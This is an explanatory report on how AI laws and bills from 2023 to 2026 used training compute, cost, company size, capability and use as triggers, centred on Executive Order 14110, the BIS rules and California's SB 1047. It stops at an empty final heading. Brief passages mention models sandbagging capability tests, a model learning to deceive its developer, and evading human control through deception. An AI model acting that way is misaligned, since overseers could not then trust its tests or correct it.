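# How AI laws and bills combined compute, cost and capability criteria, 2023 to 2026

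## What legal triggers for AI duties measure

Between 2023 and 2026, governments and legislators in the United States, the European Union, South Korea and several other places wrote laws and bills aimed at the most advanced AI models. Typical duties are to publish a safety plan, test a model for dangerous abilities, or report serious incidents to an authority. Most AI developers build nothing that would justify such duties, so each law or bill needs a trigger, which is the condition that determines which models, companies or uses of AI the duties apply to.

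Other fields of law have used triggers for decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, notes that US labour law exempts businesses with less than 500,000 dollars in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, and that banking law puts banks with 250 billion dollars or more in assets under closer supervision. A bank can tell from its assets whether the closer supervision applies. By contrast, the advocacy group ARI (2026) reports that the US federal government was regularly blocking releases of advanced models in August 2026 on "unspecified criteria". Under such criteria, a developer planning a model cannot tell whether it will be allowed to release it.

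Drafters have mostly chosen among five criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | When the figure exists | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations that go into training a model | Estimate before training, final figure at the end | The developer; a cloud provider sees part of it |
| Training cost | Money that those operations cost | Budget before training, bill afterwards | The developer and its suppliers |
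| Company revenue or spending | Size of the firm, or of its AI budget | Revenue at the end of the year, planned spending earlier | The company's finance staff and auditors |
| Capability | What the model can do, by test or by an official's judgement | During training at the earliest, more reliably afterwards | The developer, and any tester with access |
| Use | The field in which people use the model, or how many use it | At deployment | The business that deploys it, often not the developer |

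The timing in the third column limits what a law can require. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a developer can hardly follow rules about its training data if it learns only after deployment that the rules apply. The fourth column matters for enforcement. They also cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that many companies may decide a rule does not apply to them if the decision is theirs alone.

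### Training compute and how to count it

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s measures the speed of the hardware in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Some writers confuse the two. For example, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a threshold of 10^26 operations "per second", but the bill in question counted total operations.

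A developer can estimate the total before training starts, from the design of the model:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), explains where the 6 comes from. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones.

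The formula is rough but good enough for most purposes. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is about 6% lower than the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a detailed count that allows for long documents in the training data.

A second method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20 to 60% for language models, because chips are idle much of the time until data or results from other chips arrive. The two methods usually agree within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator has grounds for suspicion if a developer reports figures that differ more than tenfold.

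It is harder to decide which operations to include in the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan list choices such as whether to count repeated computation twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, and whether to include computation used to generate artificial training data with another model. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly updates the parameters of the finished model, and leave out abandoned experiments. A model near the threshold could fall above or below it depending on which operations are counted.

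Developers can roughly estimate a training run's compute months before it starts. Erben and colleagues describe these estimates as very uncertain three to twelve months ahead, when a company plans its data centres, and confident in the last two weeks before training, when it commits the chips. A cloud provider can partly check the compute used from billing records, which show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Those records give only an upper limit, and a developer can make them less informative by splitting the work between providers.

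### Training cost and the price of 10^26 operations

A cost criterion measures the same work in money. It is easier for legislators to picture, but it depends on chip prices at the time and on which expenses the law counts. Salaries and failed experiments can make up a large part of the actual cost.

Compute can be converted into cost using a chip's speed, utilisation and hourly price. Assuming 40% utilisation, a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to that of Nvidia's H100 at the 16-bit precision common in training, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. The run costs about 139 million dollars at 2 dollars per chip-hour, or 69 million at 1 dollar.

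A 100-million-dollar test and a 10^26 test set the same threshold when a chip-hour costs about 1.44 dollars. At other prices the thresholds differ, as the next table shows. Its second and fourth rows use actual prices of one-year H100 rental contracts from October 2025 and March 2026, reported in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

| Price per chip-hour (dollars) | Cost of 10^26 FLOP (million dollars) | Compute that 100 million dollars buys (FLOP) |
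|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 69 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 1.70 | 118 | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| 2.00 | 139 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 2.35 | 163 | 6.1 × 10^25 |

At 1 dollar, a model that used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP passes the compute test but fails the cost test. At 2.35 dollars, a model that used 7 × 10^25 FLOP passes the cost test but fails the compute test.

The cost of a given number of operations also depends on utilisation and numerical precision. At 2 dollars an hour, 10^26 operations cost about 278 million dollars at 20% utilisation and 93 million at 60%. Lower numerical precision roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, so it can halve the cost without changing the operation count. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at 70 million dollars, at 1.80 dollars an hour, which implies that each chip does nearly twice as much useful work as in the example here.

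Computing has become cheaper over the long run, with Heim and Koessler citing a doubling of operations per dollar every 2.1 years for AI chips. Critics of compute thresholds have generally assumed that this trend brings a fixed number of operations within reach of ever smaller firms. But the rental price rose by almost 40% in the five months between the two contracts in the table. A price rise like this means that a fixed cost threshold can also start to cover smaller training runs within months.

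### Company size, capability and use

A company trigger applies to the developer rather than to individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this approach, offer sample wording that would cover any developer that spent more than 1 billion dollars on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the list of leading firms, five to ten in the United States by their count, changes far more slowly than the models do. Some dangers also have little to do with a model's properties, such as a firm guarding a valuable algorithm badly or hiring someone who sabotages its safety systems.

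Revenue measures what customers pay a company, not what the company spends on AI. A young laboratory can spend heavily on AI before it earns much, and a supermarket chain can earn billions without training any models. Bommasani and colleagues warn that general measures of company size can miss a small developer of an influential model and catch a large firm from another industry that is only trying AI out. Counting only AI spending would exclude the supermarket chain but could still miss a small developer with a very efficient method.

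Capability is the criterion closest to what legislators worry about. A law might cover any model that reaches a certain score at finding security flaws in software, or it might describe the ability in words and let an official judge whether a model has it. Both approaches require a trained model to examine. Tests can also understate a model's ability, either because the tester prompted it badly or because the developer, or even the model, deliberately held back, which researchers call sandbagging. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if discovering a dangerous ability triggers the duties, developers have an incentive not to look for one.

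Researchers disagree about whether outsiders can check capability more easily than compute. Bommasani and colleagues note that other people can rerun a capability test, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the machines. Heim and Koessler consider compute easier to verify because a cloud provider can confirm usage without seeing the developer's secrets. The answer depends largely on whether the model is public. Anyone can test a public model, but before release, records of rented compute are probably easier to get than the model itself.

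A use trigger depends on what people do with an AI system, such as screening job applicants or deciding on loans, regardless of the system's size. A related trigger depends on the number of users, as in the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets a threshold of 45 million monthly users for online platforms. The businesses that deploy a system have most of the information about its use. The developer of a model that anyone can download may never learn where it is used.

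How an AI system is used is the natural criterion for rules on discrimination in hiring or lending, and Heim and Koessler agree that such rules should not use compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that use triggers can cover too much. They argue that a 2025 Texas bill might have required an employer who advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. They also think use triggers come too late for dangers that arise in training, such as a model that learns to deceive its developer.

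### Four ways to join criteria

Drafters can rely on one criterion or combine several. The models in this part are invented.

A joint trigger applies only when a model or company meets every condition. Suppose a law requires more than 10^26 FLOP and also more than 100 million dollars in training cost. A developer trains Heron with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 1 dollar per chip-hour. On the chip assumptions above, Heron costs about 83 million dollars to train, so the law does not cover it. Adding a condition can shrink the group covered but never enlarge it, and a developer can avoid the duties by staying under any one threshold.

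An alternative trigger applies when any one of its conditions is met. Suppose the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or used by more than 45 million people a month. Wren took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train but has 60 million monthly users, so the duties apply to its developer. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers for roughly this purpose, to cover the most widely used models as well as the largest.

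A rebuttable presumption treats a model as covered once it passes a numerical threshold, unless the developer shows otherwise. Passing the threshold therefore means that the developer has to produce the evidence. For example, Kestrel used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly all of it on satellite images. Its developer sends the authority test results showing that Kestrel cannot write software or answer questions about chemistry, and the authority releases the developer from the duties.

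Designation is a decision by an authority that a particular model or company is covered. Dunlin was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold, but officials find that it breaks into computer networks as well as the best models do, and they designate it. Designation can therefore cover models that numerical triggers miss. But it depends on an authority that notices Dunlin and has the staff to test it, and Dunlin's developer could not have known the outcome before training. For these reasons, designation works better as a backup to a numerical trigger than as a replacement for one.

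### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler published the fullest defence of compute as the starting point in 2024. It is now partly out of date because they wrote it when developers improved their models mainly through longer pre-training on more data.

They argued that compute works as a first filter even though it doesn't measure danger. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next token. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each link is loose, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but a first filter needs practical advantages more than it needs a close link to risk. A developer can calculate its compute cheaply and before training, cannot easily reduce it without making the model worse, and can have a cloud provider confirm it. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also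 excludes universities and small firms.

Heim and Koessler compared eleven possible metrics on such features. They rated compute medium for its correlation with risk, but high for ease of measurement, resistance to circumvention and outside verification. They rated capability tests medium to high for correlation with risk and low to medium for resistance to circumvention. Actual harm correlates well with risk but can't be used in advance. These ratings were first-pass judgements, and another expert could rate the metrics differently.

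A crude criterion should trigger mostly cheap duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. Expensive safeguards should depend on the test results, and developers should be free to drop early precautions that prove unnecessary. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it begins a full risk assessment.

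Heim and Koessler also expected the compute threshold to need regular revision, up or down. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips bring smaller firms over the threshold, and experience may show that the models above it are harmless. Both are reasons to raise it.

Some of the 2024 argument is out of date. Heim and Koessler advised ignoring the compute used for later fine-tuning, partly because it was usually about 1% of pre-training compute, and they expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its skill to reinforcement learning after pre-training and to extra computation while answering, known as inference. By mid-2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that post-training took 10 to 20% of a model's training compute.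 *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the existing compute thresholds and finds none that attaches a duty to inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can also get around a fixed compute threshold by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

Erben and colleagues, again including Heim, restated the case for compute thresholds more narrowly in 2025. They accepted that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, and proposed using compute to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models at any time rather than to track a fixed level of capability. They therefore recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP instead of the EU's 10^25, with a review twice a year. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats the threshold as a filter that leads to further scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues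 are less favourable. They argue that compute should never be the only criterion and that, if legislators use it at all, it is probably best used as an initial filter.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would stop using training compute as the main trigger. They argue that even a regulator that updates the compute threshold often and well will be adjusting a proxy that keeps getting worse. Their disagreement with Heim and his co-authors is largely about where dangerous abilities will first appear, and whether the size of a training run or a company's budget will better predict this.

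## US Executive Order 14110: a capability definition enforced by a compute number

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Most of it directed federal agencies to write guidance and assess risks, but section 4.2 placed duties on companies that train very large models. LawAI describes the section's compute threshold as the first to be put into use. The order defined the models of concern by their capabilities, but used the amount of training compute to decide which companies had to report.

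### The definition and the interim numbers

Section 3(k), as printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" by five features, all of which a model must have:

- training on broad data
- general use of self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data instead of from human labels
- at least tens of billions of parameters
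- applicability across a wide range of contexts
- high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or the potential for such performance after easy modification

The definition gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets; and evading human control through deception. A model capable of such tasks still meets the definition even if its safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests.

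A developer can't apply this test with confidence to a model it has not yet trained. "Tens of billions" has no exact minimum, and the last feature can only be judged from test results or a prediction. Section 4.2(b) therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to define "technical conditions" for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

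Read literally, section 4.2(b) covers "any model" above the compute threshold, whether or not it meets the definition in section 3(k). The developer of Kestrel, the invented satellite-image model from the previous section, would have to report a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations even though the model can do nothing dangerous, while the developer of Dunlin, which can break into networks, would be exempt because training took only 8 × 10^24. A model trained only on proteins would usually fall outside the definition because its data and uses are narrow, yet section 4.2(b) sets a separate threshold for such models.

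A company could have argued for a narrower reading, because the duties in section 4.2(a) fall on developers of "potential dual-use foundation models". The compute number might therefore only select among models that could plausibly meet the definition. Under that reading, the duties depend on both capability and compute. Section 4.2 does not settle the point, and it provides no procedure for developers to show that a model above the number is harmless.

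### What companies had to report, and under which power

Section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or showed an intent to do so. The reports had three subjects:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, which are its learned parameter values, and how the company protected them from theft
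- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not require a company to run such tests. Heim and Koessler argue that the reporting duty pushed companies to run them anyway, because a developer with nothing to report would look irresponsible to the regulator. (A parallel duty covered owners of large computing clusters.)

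A president can impose duties like these only under a power that Congress has already granted, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for the reports, explained the reasoning in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The act lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

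BIS then had to connect AI models to defence. It pointed out that makers of military vehicles, signal-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and argued that they would need the most capable models to remain competitive internationally. The government therefore needed to know who was building such models, whether they were reliable enough for work where an accident could kill people, and whether an enemy could disable or steal them. BIS said it needed the results of weapons tests to prepare the defence industry for hostile use of the same models. BIS was using a power to gather information, which helps explain why section 4.2 required companies to report but not to obtain a licence or wait for approval.

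### Where 10^26 came from

Neither the order nor the BIS proposal explains the choice of 10^26. The figure was in circulation at least three months before the order. It appears in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. The paper aimed to cover models with dangerous capabilities but, like the order's drafters, had no reliable way to predict those capabilities before training. It suggested, as one simple option, treating any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous.

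The same paper also considered exempting everything below the number, so that small and academic developers would know the rules did not apply to them. It put the cost of that much compute at close to 100 million dollars or more. But it made no definite recommendation, and it does not show that the order's drafters took the figure from it. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) relays a Politico report that the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, helped to draft the order, but this does not establish who chose the number.

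LawAI estimates that the 10^26 threshold was roughly five times the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order. It also reports that the compute behind leading models was growing four to five times a year, which put the threshold about one year of growth beyond GPT-4. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". No one had measured a danger that begins at 10^26. Heim and Koessler describe the threshold as designed to capture future models, on the grounds that the first models beyond the current frontier are the most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted.

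### Why biology had a lower number

Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological models generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have missed them for years. Small models can also be dangerous. LawAI describes how researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents.

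These facts explain why biology might need a lower threshold, but not why the drafters chose 10^23, and the order again gives no reason. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* surveyed nearly a hundred such models and found that several of the leading ones had used 10^22 FLOP or somewhat more. The 10^23 threshold was thus a little above most of the field, as 10^26 was for general models.

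One model in Epoch AI's survey, xTrimoPGLM-100B, had already passed the threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion protein tokens, so the formula 6ND gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the threshold. The later BIS proposal was limited to "covered U.S. persons", so it probably would not have applied to the model's developers, Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotechnology company. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Compute for biological models was growing eight to ten times a year, so the next versions of many of them could have passed it within about a year.

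One of the main advantages of a compute threshold is that it can exclude developers with small budgets, but the biology threshold of 10^23 operations was too low to do this. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, on the assumptions in the previous section, 10^26 operations cost about 139 million dollars, while 10^23 cost about 139,000 dollars, which a university laboratory can afford. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a biology threshold made sense, partly because it could cover so many developers, and partly because data quality matters much more for specialised biological tools and there is less evidence that more compute makes these tools more capable.

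The lower biology threshold was also a problem because it covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data. Meta's Galactica-120B used more than 10^23 operations and its training data included proteins, but it learned mostly from text, so Epoch AI concluded that it probably escaped the threshold. Epoch AI also calculated that a general model trained with 10^25 FLOP could learn from all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and still count as a text model, though it might match or exceed a smaller specialist model that was subject to reporting. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, observes that the lower number gives biological models more oversight than general ones, but this is true only of models trained mainly on biological data. The general model in Epoch AI's example could learn from the same sequences with less oversight.

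### Which models passed the thresholds

The largest models of 2023 and 2024 with compute estimates were trained using well under 10^26 operations. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) collected the estimates for the first three models in the table, and the figures for the other two were given earlier.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Threshold that applied | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
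| Claude 2 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 10^26 | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10^26 | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 38% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 600% |

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported that, as of February 2025, no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump had revoked the order by then, so its main threshold may never have applied to a finished model. While the order was in force, companies still had to report plans for training runs above that threshold.

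Many developers do not publish their training compute, so a list of the models above 10^26 today would have to rely on outside estimates. A rough projection from Llama 3.1 in July 2024, using the trend of four to five times growth a year, puts the largest training runs past 10^26 in early 2025 and at around 10^27 by autumn 2026. If growth stayed anywhere near that rate, a threshold meant for the next generation would by now cover the leading models of several companies.

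### Objections from both sides

The order required companies training a model above the threshold to describe their plans and security to the government, but it did not limit the size of model they could train. The loudest criticism came from investors. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do" and asked what would happen if 10^26 was the size of model needed to "cure cancer". In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, told developers who passed the threshold to expect to spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies.

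*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviews objections to rules based on compute. One that applies to the order is that a government file on the leading companies' computing and training plans would be a prime target for spies. BIS promised confidential treatment under the Defense Production Act, but it also asked the public how it should collect and store the data, so it had not yet settled on a method. Another objection, that licences would shut out competitors and let large firms capture the regulator, applies poorly because the order did not require licences.

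Researchers who work with open models criticized the use of compute as a measure. Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, wrote in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute thresholds as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts openly available models, told reporters that the threshold had been set in good faith but was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models. Jernite also said that a modest model in very wide use could affect society more than a huge experimental one. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, acknowledged that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted. But he considered them the best measure available and did not think their flaws justified having no rules.

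*Frontier AI Regulation* had warned that one developer could openly release a model just below a compute threshold and another could continue training it past that threshold. The paper suggested minimal rules for open release that would start at one or two orders of magnitude less compute. Section 4.2 of the order contains no such rules.

Other critics thought 10^26 was too high. *Data-Centric AI Governance* called it arbitrary and argued that some existing models were already good enough for harmful uses, although they all fell below it. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023), in a version revised after the order was revoked, proposes a US register of all training runs above 10^25 FLOP and calls the order's rule "slightly weaker". Scott Wiener, the California state senator who used 10^26 in his own bill, defended the higher figure. He wrote that developers had tested the existing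 public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that a threshold above them spared models known to be unable to cause critical harm.

Wiener and his opponents were mostly talking about different harms. Existing models could already help with fraud or propaganda, and a threshold of 10^26 operations did not address that. In 2023, a threshold slightly above the training compute of the best models tested so far was a reasonable early warning of new and much more dangerous abilities, provided that someone kept adjusting it.

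### The proposed rule and the revocation

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a one-off mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It published its proposal for permanent reporting on 11 September 2024 and gave the public a month to comment.

Under the proposal, a company would have to notify BIS each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to begin within six months. For example, a notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

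The BIS proposal specified that training included fine-tuning as well as pre-training, and that one multiplication followed by one addition counted as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by treating the pair as one. It also changed the wording of the trigger from the compute used to train a model to the compute used in a "training run". A model built in two separate runs of 6 × 10^25 operations would pass the order's threshold, but its developer could have argued that neither run passed the proposal's threshold.

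BIS repeated the capability definition almost word for word and said it intended the rule for dual-use foundation models. But the clause that triggered a notice mentioned only compute, so a company could tell whether it had to notify BIS without judging whether its model was dangerous.

The Federal Register notice estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. BIS expected more companies to exceed the thresholds as the technology advanced, but said that updating them might limit the increase.

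BIS never finalized the rule. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Executive Order 14179, issued later that month, told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). Some later accounts, including *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, wrongly attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179.

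The quarterly notices therefore never started, and the Commerce Department never replaced the interim numbers with technical conditions. BIS did survey companies in January 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still credits the order with showing that governments can administer reporting based on compute, but notes that nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company tried to evade them. There is little evidence for the first claim, because BIS chose the companies it surveyed and never had to find one that had failed to report.

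Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. Its Federal Register text describes a voluntary framework in which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The new order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported, whereas section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 did.

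## Computing clusters and cloud customers as triggers

Before a company can train a very large model, it has to install or rent tens of thousands of chips. Executive Order 14110 attached reporting duties to both steps, in addition to requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them, and cloud providers were to report foreign customers who trained large models.

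### The order's cluster test

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to tell the Commerce Department where it was and how much computing power it had. This applied to individuals and universities as well as companies, whatever they planned to do with the machines. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the order's text in the Federal Register counted a cluster only if it met three conditions:

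- the machines stood together in a single data centre
- networking of over 100 Gbit/s (billion bits per second) connected them, directly or through one another
- their theoretical maximum capacity for training AI was 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second

The networking condition makes sense because chips that train one model constantly exchange results, so even a large number of machines on slow links could not do the same job.

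The 10^20 figure is a speed in operations per second, while 10^26 is a total number of operations. A cluster needs about 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, to meet the 10^20 threshold. At 40% utilisation, it performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second and reaches 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Smaller clusters can also reach 10^26, but they take longer.

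| Chips | Theoretical maximum (FLOP/s) | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | Meets the 10^20 condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 29 | Yes |
| 50,000 | 5 × 10^19 | 58 | No |
| 25,000 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 116 | No |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | 289 | No |

A company with 25,000 chips could therefore train a reportable model in under four months without owning a reportable cluster, though it would still have had to report the training run. The gap was wider for biological models, whose threshold was 10^23 operations. One hundred chips can do that much work in 29 days, and the order set no lower cluster threshold for these models.

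The test could also cover clusters that never train anything. A company that used 100,000 chips only to answer users' questions would still have to report them, because they could be used for training. That seems acceptable, since the company would have to disclose only the cluster's location and capacity.

### Changes in the September 2024 proposal

When BIS proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024, it kept the figure of 10^20 but changed the other two conditions. The Federal Register notice raised the networking figure from over 100 to over 300 Gbit/s, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) also notes. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. BIS did not explain either change. The higher networking figure would narrow the rule's coverage, while dropping the single-site requirement would widen it.

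A company running 120,000 chips in one building on 200 Gbit/s links would have to report under the order but not under the proposal. Now suppose a second company has 60,000 chips in each of two buildings, with 400 Gbit/s networking within and between them. The order would not cover these buildings because each falls short of 10^20, but the proposal would treat them as one cluster with a capacity of 1.2 × 10^20.

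BIS also specified that owners should calculate capacity "without sparsity". Sparsity is a technique for skipping multiplications by zero, and chipmakers often advertise speeds twice as high with it. But neither text specified the numerical precision. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so on a strict reading of "theoretical maximum", about 50,000 of them would reach the threshold.

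The BIS proposal would have set the same quarterly notice deadlines for clusters as for training runs: 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. BIS never finalized it, and the order's own cluster test lapsed with the order in January 2025.

### Checking cloud customers

The rules for cloud providers began with a concern that hackers could rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators traced them. On 19 January 2021, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. Executive Order 14110 added reports on AI training. BIS combined the identity checks and reports in a January 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*.

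Its legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. This helps explain why the trigger depended on the customer's nationality. An American customer could train the same model on the same chips without the cloud provider having to report it.

Under the identification rules, providers would collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would have to verify identities only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, meaning people who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. They would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. They would also have to require foreign resellers to carry out the same checks and, within 30 days,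 drop any that failed to do so. These rules had no size threshold, so they would apply even to the rental of a single small server.

The training reports were narrower. A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction that "results or could result" in a foreign person training a "large AI model with potential capabilities" for malicious cyber activity. The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the model's weights.

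BIS defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts, so providers could not escape the duty by asking no questions. In one of its examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer partly with credits for its own cloud. The investor has to report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train such a model. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to 1 million dollars and up to 20 years in prison.

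### A size test and a capability test in one definition

The phrase "large AI model with potential capabilities" combines two criteria, and the proposed definition joined them as follows:

(technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model OR other "technical parameters of concern") AND capabilities that could aid malicious cyber activity

A cloud provider is poorly placed to judge the capability criterion, because its billing records show usage, not what the resulting model can do. Yet the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* that providers would be responsible for deciding whether a customer might be training a covered model.

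The capability half of the definition also excluded very few models. BIS's list of malicious activities included disinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords or access), and almost any good language model can write a convincing fraudulent email. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could capture all sufficiently large models.

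BIS planned to publish technical conditions for identifying covered models, which might include a pre-training compute threshold. A model that met them would count as covered, so providers would not have to assess its capabilities themselves. Until then, Executive Order 14110 presumed that a model had the capability if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the 10^20 test.

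A foreign customer who trained a model for five months on a rented 25,000-chip cluster would have used about 1.3 × 10^26 operations but fallen outside this joint trigger because the cluster was too small. An American company that did the same would have had to report the training run under the order's main rule, which had no cluster condition.

### SB 1047's duty on cluster operators

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that defined covered models by training compute and cost, would have required checks on customers of any nationality. Its definition of a computing cluster used the order's thresholds of 100 Gbit/s and 10^20 operations per second but did not require a single data centre.

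When a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model, the cluster operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's training and models promptly. The operator could tell from its own booking system when to begin these checks, without judging what any model could do.

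The bill still treated large and small operators differently, even when they rented out the same number of chips. At 40% utilisation, 30,000 chips reach 10^26 operations in about 96 days. The operator of a 100,000-chip cluster would have had to check a customer renting that many, but the operator of a 40,000-chip cluster would not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

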